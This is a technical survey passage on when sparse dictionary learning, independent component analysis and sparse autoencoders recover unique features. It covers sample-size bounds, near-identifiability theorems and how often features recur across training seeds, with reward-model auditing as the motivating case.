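There are $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, and using $k\binom{m}{k}$ points for each gives the $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples in Hillar and Sommer's main theorem. One carefully constructed set of codes of this size works for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. They also give a smaller figure for random data. If the dictionary is fixed first, and supports are then drawn uniformly and activations at random, $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{m}{k}$ samples give a unique answer with probability at least $1 - \beta$.

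| Dictionary | Supports, $\binom{m}{k}$ | Constructed codes, $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | Random codes, $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{m}{k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 16$, $k = 3$ | 560 | 940,800 | 2,240/β |
| $m = 16{,}384$, $k = 64$ | about $3.7 \times 10^{180}$ | about $10^{363}$ | about $2.4 \times 10^{182}$/β |

For the small dictionary and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula for random sampling gives 224,000 samples. The formula is safe only for small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, it gives 4,480 samples, an average of eight per support, but about 24 of the 560 supports would receive fewer than the four required for the proof.

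No training set could approach the figures for the large dictionary. But these sample sizes are sufficient, not necessary, so a smaller dataset may still have a unique answer. They are so large because the proof requires every combination of $k$ features, including combinations that would never occur in real text, and allows for the worst possible alternative dictionary. Hillar and Sommer report that in computer experiments with moderate compression (dictionaries not much wider than the data's dimension), sparse coding seems to need less data than their bounds require, though they leave open how much the bounds could be lowered.

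Training may also fail to find the unique answer. The theorem covers dictionaries that reproduce the data, but training can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Different seeds could then give different dictionaries even though the best one is unique. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), some conditions for local optima in standard dictionary learning need no assumptions about the data, but equally general results about the global optimum require new formulations of the problem.

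### Noise, missing combinations and extra width

Garfinkle and Hillar relaxed several of these requirements. Most usefully, the data don't have to contain every combination of features, as long as the supports containing a given feature have no other feature in common, every feature belongs to the same number of supports, and the directions involved are sufficiently independent. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a circle, the 16 sets of three neighbours meet the first two conditions. Feature 3 belongs to {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {3,4,5}, which have only feature 3 in common. Using only these 16 sets requires 17,936 samples instead of 940,800.

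For the large dictionary, the same arrangement reduces the number of supports to 16,384, but each one still needs so many samples that the total is about $4 \times 10^{186}$. This is because the competing dictionary may use any of its own supports. The total becomes manageable only if $k$ is small and fixed, or if the competing codes also use a limited number of combinations.

The requirement about shared supports explains the earlier example of citations and formal tone. If every response with citations is also formal, each support that contains the citation direction $u$ also contains the formality direction $v$. Intersections can then isolate the plane through $u$ and $v$, but not $u$ alone. If negative activations are allowed, any direction $u + cv$ could replace $u$ and fit equally well, with the activation of $v$ adjusted to compensate. A few responses with citations and an informal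 tone could resolve this ambiguity, but more samples of the same kind wouldn't.

Noise makes the answer approximate. Suppose a competing dictionary reproduces each data point to within an error $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every true direction has a counterpart in the competing dictionary within a distance $C\varepsilon$, after reordering and rescaling. The constant $C$ depends on the data and the dictionary, and it is large when the subspaces that have to be told apart nearly coincide.

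Garfinkle and Hillar use an example to show that one blended feature can replace two real ones when the permitted error is too large. The data points are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the dictionary has the single useful direction $(0.5, 0.5)$. With an activation of 1, this direction reconstructs both points with an error of 0.71. The same approach also covers an objective that sets no fixed limit on active features but minimizes their total number while keeping the error below a threshold.

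The theorem also allows the learned dictionary to be too wide, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the width grows. If each true feature belongs to $r$ of the supports and the learned dictionary has $e$ features too many, it must still contain at least $m - (r-1)e$ of the $m$ true feature directions. In the circular example, $r = 3$. A dictionary of width 17 contains at least 14 of the 16 true features, so two such dictionaries must share at least 12. At width 20, each dictionary is guaranteed to contain only eight, and two dictionaries might have none of them in common. At width 24, none are guaranteed. These are lower bounds, so a dictionary that is too wide may still recover every true feature in practice.

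Even the spark condition is stronger than necessary for finding the directions. Garfinkle and Hillar construct a dictionary of six directions in five dimensions in which some vectors have two different 2-sparse codes. Its directions are still identifiable because the ambiguous combinations don't occur together in the data.

### Dictionaries no wider than the data

The number of samples needed can fall sharply when the dictionary has no more directions than the data has dimensions and those directions are linearly independent. Researchers call this complete dictionary learning. Once the directions are known, linear algebra gives the codes, so only the directions need to be identified.

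Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, illustrate the problem in three dimensions with $k = 2$, where every data point lies on one of three planes, each spanned by two of the three dictionary directions. An earlier paper claimed that three points on each plane, any two of them linearly independent, were enough to determine the dictionary. Cohen and Gillis disproved this by finding nine points that meet the condition but fit exactly two different dictionaries. Such coincidences have probability zero if the points are random.

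Nine points can also be enough if four lie on one plane, three on another and two on the last. Any other plane through the origin meets the first plane in a line, which can contain only one of its four points. Three other planes could therefore cover only three of them, so any valid dictionary has to include the first plane. The three points on the second plane fix it in the same way, since only two planes are still unknown. The remaining two points fix the last plane, and the intersections of the planes give the directions.

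In general, it is sufficient to have

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m(m-2)}{m-k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

points on each subspace spanned by all but one of the directions, with any $m-1$ of those points independent. The total grows roughly as $m^3/(m-k)^2$, which is proportional to $m$ if a fixed share of each code is zero. This is far better than a bound that counts combinations.

The condition that the points be independent severely limits the result for very sparse codes. With $m = 32$ and $k = 4$, about the size of the dictionaries that Movva and colleagues trained on text embeddings, the formula requires 35 points on each subspace, any 31 of them independent. Each subspace leaves out one feature, and each of the other 31 would have to be active in at least five of the 35 points. Otherwise, 31 points would lack both features and lie in only 30 dimensions, so they couldn't be independent. This requires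 at least 155 activations, but 35 points with four active features each have only 140. The condition therefore can't be met, and only the theorems that count combinations still apply.

### When independence takes the place of sparsity

ICA starts from the same equation, $h = As$, where the activations $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are called sources. The sources may all be active at once, but ICA assumes they are statistically independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the two theories as closely related, because a probabilistic version of dictionary learning differs from ICA only in having noise and more features than dimensions.

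The central result is Comon's theorem of 1994. If $A$ is square and invertible and no source is constant, the data determine the directions, apart from order, sign and scale, if and only if at most one source has a Gaussian (normal) distribution. A rotation shows why two Gaussian sources are too many. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and define

$$r_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

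These are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, because the joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ depends only on the distance from the origin and looks the same from every angle. The data can therefore be written in two ways:

$$s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 = r_1\,\frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt 2} + r_2\,\frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Rotating by any other angle gives another dictionary, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. The usual comparison of dictionaries by cosine similarity could miss this failure. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, every rotation in their plane leaves each new direction within 45 degrees of an original one, ignoring sign. Their absolute cosine similarity is therefore at least 0.707, which counts as a match at the usual cut-off of 0.7.

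Now let each source be +1 or −1 with equal probability. If $r_1$ is zero, the two sources have opposite signs, so $r_2$ is $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. If $r_1$ is not zero, the sources have the same sign, so $r_2$ is zero. The rotated sources are uncorrelated but dependent, so an ICA method can reject them.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. First rescale the data so that the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, which is always possible here. The log density of the data is then a sum of one function $g_i$ per source, and its matrix of second derivatives is

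$$\sum_i g_i''(a_i \cdot h)\; a_i a_i^\top .$$

The directions $a_i$ are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the numbers $g_i''$ are its eigenvalues. The directions of any other dictionary with independent sources must also be eigenvectors of this matrix. If all the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors are unique apart from order and sign. For a Gaussian with variance 1, $g_i''$ equals −1 everywhere. Two Gaussian sources therefore share an eigenvalue at every point, and any rotation of their directions is allowed. If at most one source is Gaussian, there is a point where all the eigenvalues differ.

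### More sources than dimensions

Directions can be identifiable even when the dictionary has more of them than the input has dimensions. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, recall an earlier result that if no source is Gaussian, the directions are identifiable exactly when no two of them are parallel. They then show that with a single Gaussian source, the dictionary is identifiable for almost every choice of directions if its width is at most $d(d-1)/2$. This limit is 294,528 for $d = 768$, far above the width of most SAEs.

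Some dictionaries still don't give a unique answer. Wang and Seigal show that with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and a Gaussian source on the third, some data fit equally well if $(1,2)$ replaces $(1,1)$, because part of the Gaussian variation can move to another source while all the sources remain independent. In two dimensions, adding any third direction allows this failure. In $d \geq 3$ dimensions, a dictionary of at most $d(d-1)/2$ directions can fail this way only for exceptional choices of directions.

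Even when the three directions are known, the source values may not be unique. For the data point $(2,2)$, the activations $(2,2,0)$, $(0,0,2)$ and $(1,1,1)$ all reproduce it. Independence makes some of these more probable than others, but it doesn't rule any of them out in general. Let the reward head have weights $w = (1,0)$, so that the score is 2 apart from a constant. With $(2,2,0)$ the first feature accounts for all of the score, and with $(0,0,2)$ the third does. Two dictionaries could therefore agree on every direction and still attribute the reward to different features. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity, because $(0,0,2)$ is the only code left if only one feature may be active.

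*Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) uses three terms to distinguish such cases. A model is identifiable if the data determine its directions, and separable if a linear transformation can also recover the sources. It is unique if the data determine both the directions and the distribution of each source. A wide dictionary can be unique without being separable. An analyst would then know how often a feature is strongly active across the dataset, but not how active it is on a given response.

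### Nonlinear mixing

All these results depend on the data being a weighted sum of directions. If $h = f(s)$ for some unknown invertible function $f$, independence alone no longer determines the sources. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions when $f$ is unrestricted.

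A construction from the 1950s by the mathematician Georges Darmois illustrates this. Suppose the data record the length of each response and its share of technical words, both treated as continuous. One can replace the share of technical words with its percentile among responses of the same length. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every length, so it is independent of length. Length and the percentile are therefore two independent sources that fully determine the data. One could also start with the share of technical words and convert length to a percentile, or start with any smooth mixture of the two. Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't make the answer unique, because a further transformation can give each source any continuous distribution.

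An SAE's decoder is linear. If the network combines the underlying properties of a text nonlinearly in its activations, a dictionary could reconstruct those activations well and be unique as a linear description without revealing those properties.

Observing an auxiliary variable $u$ that changes the distributions of the sources, such as the topic of the prompt, can restore uniqueness. In the example, the percentile is independent of length across all responses, but it may rise with length among answers to legal questions and fall with length among answers to medical ones. If the true sources are independent within each topic, such a dependence would rule out the percentile as a true source. Each topic adds constraints that a false solution has to satisfy.

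Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that $n$ sources are independent once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u).$$

The variable $u$ must also affect the sources in sufficiently different ways. At every point, there must be $2n+1$ values of $u$ such that subtracting the first and second derivatives of the functions $q_i$ at one value from those at the other $2n$ gives $2n$ linearly independent vectors. Ten sources would need at least 21 topics. Gaussian sources don't meet this condition if $u$ changes only their means and variances.

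Their method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of $h$ and $u$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled. If the data is unlimited and the network is flexible enough to represent the solution, its hidden units recover the sources, up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each one. The network could return a source's cube or logarithm, so even here a source's scale has no fixed meaning. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that such guarantees don't specify how much data is enough.

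The two guarantees fail under different conditions. Correlated features violate ICA's assumption of independence, but sparse coding's guarantee can still hold if each feature also occurs apart from the others. If many features are active on every input, sparse coding's guarantee fails, but ICA's still holds if the features are independent and non-Gaussian.

| Setting | Assumptions | What the data then determine |
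|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, known dictionary | Spark condition | Codes |
| Sparse coding, unknown dictionary of the correct width | Spark condition, sufficiently varied supports, enough samples | Directions and codes |
| Linear ICA, no more sources than dimensions | Independent sources, at most one Gaussian, independent directions | Directions and source values |
| Linear ICA, more sources than dimensions | Independent non-Gaussian sources, no parallel directions | Directions, but generally not source values |
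| Nonlinear ICA | Independent sources only | Neither the sources nor the mixing function |
| Nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable | Sources independent given the variable, which changes their distributions in enough ways | Sources, apart from a separate transformation of each |

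## Do those guarantees cover sparse autoencoders as they are trained?

The guarantees only partly cover trained SAEs. Researchers have adapted the uniqueness theorems to SAEs, but the adapted versions assume much smaller reconstruction errors than SAEs achieve on a real network's activations. The theorems also describe the solution that training ought to find, but training doesn't always find it. Two SAEs trained on the same data can disagree because several dictionaries fit equally well, because training stops at different local optima, or because the encoder can't compute the best code.

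### The conditions for a TopK SAE

Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. Two runs must learn the same directions, apart from order, sign and scale, under these conditions:

1. Every code has at most $k$ active features.
2. The reconstruction error is close to zero on data that are varied enough for the theorem.
3. The encoder $E$ inverts the decoder, so that $E(Az) = z$ for every $k$-sparse code $z$.

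The third condition, which Song and colleagues call the round-trip property, replaces the spark condition. If two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ produced the same vector, the encoder would have to return both $z$ and $z'$ for that vector. The encoder returns only one code for each vector, so $z$ and $z'$ must be the same.

TopK meets the first condition by design. Researchers can measure the reconstruction error on new activations and estimate the round-trip error by decoding random sparse codes and encoding the results. But they can't check whether the data are varied enough, because that depends on the unknown codes behind the activations. For this reason, Song and colleagues treat agreement between SAEs trained on a language model as evidence of consistency, not as a case of the theorem.

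The round-trip property can't hold exactly for an ordinary encoder if the dictionary is wider than the activation vector and $k$ is at least 2. The encoder multiplies $Az$ by $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a constant and keeps the $k$ largest results. If it returns every code exactly, its estimate of one active feature can't depend on the strength of another. $W_{\text{enc}}A$ would then have to be the identity matrix, whose rank equals the dictionary's width, but the rank of $W_{\text{enc}}A$ can't exceed $d$, the length of the activation vector.

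An approximate round trip still guarantees the spark condition, provided the encoder's error is always below 70% of the code's length. Song and colleagues show that if the condition fails, two codes with no active features in common produce the same vector. The encoder then returns the same answer for both. Because the codes are perpendicular, that answer must miss at least one of them by more than 70% of that code's length. The encoder's error must stay below 70% for every combination of $k$ features, though, and a test on random codes could miss the exceptions.

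Another problem is that the proof concerns an encoder that keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, while most trained TopK SAEs allow only positive activations. Their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. If a dictionary contains both $a$ and $-a$, an activation of 1 on the first gives the same vector as an activation of −1 on the second, so the spark condition fails even for $k = 1$. An SAE restricted to positive activations would never produce the activation of −1, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover its dictionary.

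### Simulations with known features

Song and colleagues tested the theory on data they generated from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They trained SAEs of width 16 from five seeds. The average absolute cosine similarity between learned and true features was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones (ReLU with an L1 penalty). Agreement between runs was close to these values at the end of training. They used 50,000 samples, about a twentieth of the number the theorem requires at this size.

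The standard SAE's score of 0.63 may be little better than chance. In eight dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine similarity of almost 0.7 with the nearest of 16 others, although one-to-one matching lowers the score expected by chance. Exact sparsity may not explain the whole difference, because the simulated activations could be negative. A ReLU encoder can't represent negative activations, unlike the TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof.

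Recovery and agreement both fell when the dictionary had the wrong width:

| True features | Width | Active at a time | Recovery of true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | Similar |
| 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the wide dictionary, the recovery score uses only the 80 learned features that best match the true ones, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. Two SAEs could therefore each contain every true feature and still get a low PW-MCC because of the other 80.

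The narrow dictionary's recovery score is misleadingly high. Song and colleagues repeated the test with 20-dimensional data and got almost the same scores. In 20 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 others, so a recovery of 0.75 is only slightly better than chance.

A single dictionary can be too wide for common features and too narrow for rare ones. Song and colleagues divided 800 true features into ten groups of unequal frequency and trained SAEs of width 80. A group ten times as common as another received about 22 times as many learned features. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true features and a width of 1,000, frequently active features matched more closely across runs than rare ones did.

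They also varied $k$ in data with 40 true features, eight of them active at a time. Recovery was best at $k = 8$, dropped sharply for smaller values and declined slowly for larger ones. They advise choosing a value slightly too high when the right one is unknown. The uniqueness theorem can't explain this result because the data had only eight dimensions, and any eight independent directions can reproduce every point in that space exactly.

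### The same dictionary with different codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello) examines agreement in codes as well as directions. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two runs with unlimited data must produce almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

Matching dictionaries aren't enough for this. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct every input equally well while using different features. Their construction for $k = 2$ includes the directions

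$$a_1 = (1,0), \quad a_2 = (0,1), \quad a_3 = (0.894,\, 0.447), \quad a_4 = (0.447,\, 0.894).$$

The vector $(1.5, 1.5)$ can be written as $1.5a_1 + 1.5a_2$ or, up to rounding, as $1.118a_3 + 1.118a_4$. Suppose a reward head has weights $w = (1,-1)$. In the first code, one active feature raises the score by 1.5 and the other lowers it by 1.5, while in the second the effects are +0.5 and −0.5. Two auditors with identical dictionaries could therefore find effects per active feature that differ by a factor of three, depending on which code each used.

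This is an extreme case. All the directions in the construction lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary could represent very little of a real network's activations. The theorem doesn't show how often trained SAEs have this problem.

The restricted isometry property would exclude such dictionaries. It requires that combining up to $2k$ directions roughly preserves the length of the code. With 4,096 features and $k = 40$, that means checking about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 features. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur. For any two inputs from the data, let $S$ be the set of features active on either one. The approximate restricted isometry property holds at level $\delta$ if, for every such $S$, the usual inequalities hold with that $\delta$ for every code that uses only features in $S$. This is much weaker than the full property for large combinations,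 but it still restricts every pair, because any two features that the SAE ever uses appear together in some $S$, so their absolute cosine similarity can't exceed $\delta$.

For features with directions of length one, Nelson and colleagues measure how far a set is from being perpendicular by

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos^2(a_i, a_j),$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the features in $S$. They estimate it from the 80 features that respond most strongly to each input. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768, or 0.10. A TopK SAE trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M had a value of 0.18. Adding $R$ to the training loss reduced the value to 0.11 in an otherwise similar SAE that allows negative activations, so its features were almost as spread out as random directions.

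### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs of the same width are nearly identifiable if both meet the approximate restricted isometry property with $\delta < 1$ and the following also holds:

- For every feature, some two inputs have only that feature in common.
- Among inputs with the same active features, the activations vary in all $k$ dimensions.
- The inputs have limited length, and the reconstruction error on every input is below a certain limit.

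The differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes then shrink to zero in proportion to the reconstruction error. The proof matches and intersects subspaces, as Hillar and Sommer's does, but also tracks the error at each step.

Nelson and colleagues found a mistake in their first published proof when they translated the argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed only that each combination of features in the first SAE has a varied batch of inputs, but the argument needs those inputs to share a combination in the second SAE too. They repaired the proof by making a stronger assumption. Lean has checked the main argument, but not the step that derives the varied batch from the new assumption.

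The limit on the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is very strict:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how varied the codes are. For inputs of length one and $k = 40$, the limit can't exceed about 0.0066, even if the features in every set $S$ are perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues scaled their Pythia activations to length one, and the TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166. Its typical error was therefore about 0.41, roughly 60 times the 0.0066 maximum. The limit the proof guarantees is far lower, because its value for $\zeta$ shrinks as the number of possible combinations grows. With 4,096 features and 40 active, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ combinations.

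So the theorem doesn't cover these SAEs, though they could still agree well.

### Near-perfect agreement in simulations, but not on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK, which other researchers had proposed, keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent two opposite directions. The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds the penalty on $R$. The iSAE-ME also has a multistep encoder, which revises its code five times:

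$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(M z^{(t-1)} + W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0.$$

The learned matrix $M$ lets each feature's activation respond to the others that were active in the previous step.

They trained each type from several seeds, on Pythia's activations and on data simulated from 4,096 random directions. Both kinds of data had 768 dimensions, and every SAE had 4,096 features with 40 active. After pairing the features of two runs, they measured how many active features the runs shared on the same input. They report this as the size of the intersection divided by that of the union, and the table shows it as an approximate number out of 40.

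| SAE | Simulation: squared error | Simulation: PW-MCC | Simulation: shared active features | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: PW-MCC | Pythia: shared active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 8 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 26 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 26 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 40 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 |

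In the simulation, iSAE-ME runs with different seeds agreed almost perfectly, even though their typical error of about 0.03 was above the theorem's limit. A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more repeatable dictionary, however. On Pythia, iSAE-ME again had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs shared the fewest features. AbsTopK runs agreed best, even though AbsTopK reconstructed slightly worse than TopK.

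The ranking on Pythia depends partly on the measure. The iSAE-ME runs overlapped less in their active features than the TopK runs, but their codes differed less in total, by 0.30 of their average length compared with 0.49 for TopK. The iSAE-ME runs probably disagreed more often about weakly active features, which affect the overlap as much as strongly active ones.

The simulation also favours SAEs that allow negative activations. Its true activations are positive or negative with equal probability, so a TopK SAE would need two features for each true direction but has only enough for one each. On Pythia's activations, allowing negative values didn't improve reconstruction. On DINOv2, an image model, the iSAE-ME again had the lowest error and the lowest PW-MCC. Nelson and colleagues didn't test a reward model, and reward training could change the activations enough to alter these results.

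### Does training find the true features?

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the true features are unique and whether training finds them. The paper assumes that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few true features, with positive weights.

Their uniqueness result requires the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular and the features to occur together rarely. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of true features. For 65,536 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.4%. In a simulation with 256 true features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. Many properties of text, such as citations and a formal tone, occur together far more often than that. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem allows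 a wider dictionary to split one feature into several.

Chen and colleagues then prove that a simplified training method recovers the true features. The method gives every learned feature the same fixed negative bias, which sets how often the feature is active, and trains each feature independently of the others. If the bias is in the right range, the SAE is wide enough and the true features are about equally common, then with high probability every true feature has a matching learned feature that points in almost the same direction after a constant number of training steps.

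The required width is enormous. It is roughly

$$n \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/q^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs on which a learned feature is active and $q$ is the strength of a true feature in a code of length one. With 384 true features, three equally strong ones active at a time and $p = 0.01$, the formula gives about 384 million. Chen and colleagues' simulations needed only about three learned features per true one. In ordinary training, once one feature has learned a direction, the reconstruction already includes it and other features have less reason to learn it again. The proof ignores this effect.

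The theorem also doesn't guarantee that two runs will learn the same dictionary. Each dictionary would contain the true features, but the hundreds of millions of other entries could differ from seed to seed.

The requirement that features be equally common is unrealistic for text. In simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest, recovery fell substantially once the rarer half was less than 30% as common. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Group Bias Adaptation, which gives different groups of features different target frequencies. It recovered a good part of the rarer features even when they were less than 10% as common as the rest.

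Chen and colleagues tested this method on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using SAEs with about 66,000 features and three seeds. The method's features recurred across seeds more often than those of a TopK SAE, but an SAE with an L1 penalty did better in three of four comparisons. TopK came last, although Song and colleagues found it among the most repeatable designs on another language model. The results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues compared only features with unusually strong or distinctive activations, which made up at most 0.3% of the dictionary (about 200 features).

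Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They study an SAE with no constant terms, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They prove that the best such SAE recovers every true feature if almost no input has more than one active feature and no two true directions have a positive cosine similarity. If the SAE's width also equals the number of true features, this solution is unique up to the order of the features. When several features are active at once, the best SAE can recover some of them too weakly or not at all.

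Neither assumption fits the SAEs that researchers use, which often have dozens of active features per input. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can have pairwise cosine similarities of zero or less, while many SAEs are 8 to 32 times as wide as the activation vector. Cui and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 true features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could meet this requirement. Learned features still became more specific as the true features became rarer. This suggests that sparsity helps even when the theorem's conditions don't hold, but not that recovery is complete.

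### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

If several dictionaries or codes fit equally well, better training won't remove the disagreement. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the true features point along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, leaving the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$. Their SAE returns activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest true feature looks weak and another disappears. No encoder could recover the two opposing activations from this vector alone, because it contains only their difference.

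A local optimum is different because a better solution exists. Suppose the data lie equally often along three lines in the plane, at 0, 20 and 90 degrees, and an SAE has three features with one active at a time. Features along the three lines would reconstruct the data perfectly, but one seed might lead to features at 10, 90 and 95 degrees. The feature at 10 degrees is used for the first two lines, the one at 90 degrees is used for the third, and the one at 95 degrees is not the best choice for any input. No small change to any of the features reduces the error, so training stops. Local optima that are worse than the best solution are called spurious minima, which *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses.

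The encoder can still make errors when the dictionary is correct. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and a simple nonlinearity can't recover all sparse codes, even when they are sparse enough to be uniquely recoverable. The proof uses the same limit on rank that rules out an exact round trip. The difference between the encoder's code and the best one is called the amortisation gap. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) attributes this gap to the encoder's simple form, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) says that it closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

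Another example from Cui and colleagues shows this gap. Three true features point 120 degrees apart:

$$a_1 = (0,1), \quad a_2 = (0.866,-0.5), \quad a_3 = (-0.866,-0.5).$$

Activations of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the vector $(0.173, 0.3)$. The SAE's encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which reconstruct only $(0, 0.3)$. Activations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the vector exactly with the same dictionary, so they are a better sparse code than the one the encoder found. They differ from the true activations but give the same vector, because adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the vector unchanged.

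To see how much of the disagreement comes from this gap, Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder, as Choi and colleagues did. They used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the feature that best explains the remaining part of the vector. For AbsTopK SAEs in the simulation, this raised the overlap between runs from about 26 to 38 of the 40 active features, so most of the disagreement in codes there came from the encoder. On Pythia, however, the same replacement reduced the overlap from about 31 to 23.

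The Pythia result suggests that a stronger encoder alone won't make codes repeatable on real activations, and the iSAE-ME results point the same way. The Pythia result doesn't mean that the ordinary encoder finds the best codes, because orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) can make poor choices too. When two features fit almost equally well, a small difference between dictionaries can change which one OMP picks first.

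Nelson and colleagues suspect that local optima cause most of the remaining disagreement on Pythia, though they say their dictionaries may also be too small. Their results don't settle this, because many equally good dictionaries would also produce low reconstruction errors and poor agreement. A more direct test would be to compute codes for every run's dictionary with the same strong method and compare the errors. If one dictionary had a clearly higher error, its training must have stopped short of the best solution. Equal errors could mean either that the data allow several best dictionaries or that every run stopped at an equally poor local optimum.

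## How many features recur when only the random seed changes?

In most comparisons of TopK SAEs, between 30% and 75% of one dictionary's features have a match in another dictionary trained with a different seed. The share varies with dictionary width, the number of active features, training length and the matching rule. These measurements come from language models, so they are only a guide to what an auditor of a reward model should expect.

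Most of the evidence comes from Paulo and Belrose; Song and colleagues; Gerasimov and colleagues; and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The table shows their main experiments with TopK SAEs. Most used the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Paulo and Belrose used the output of a feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

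| Study | Language model | Dictionary | Training tokens | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 32,768 features | 8 billion | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 features, $k = 20$ | 500 million | Average over one-to-one pairs | PW-MCC 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 features, $k = 80$ | 500 million | Average over one-to-one pairs | PW-MCC 0.79 |
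| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 features, $k = 64$ | 1 billion | Best match at least 0.7 | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 8,192 features, $k = 64$ | 1 billion | Best match at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% stable |

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training text in the same order across runs. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Retraining an SAE on reshuffled data might therefore produce less agreement.

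### Some features almost always recur and others almost never do

Paulo and Belrose found even less overlap in Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, where only 30% of about 131,000 features passed their test. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no match in any of the other eight. About 35% had none, so features must differ widely in how likely they are to recur. The share without a match fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero, so some features may never recur.

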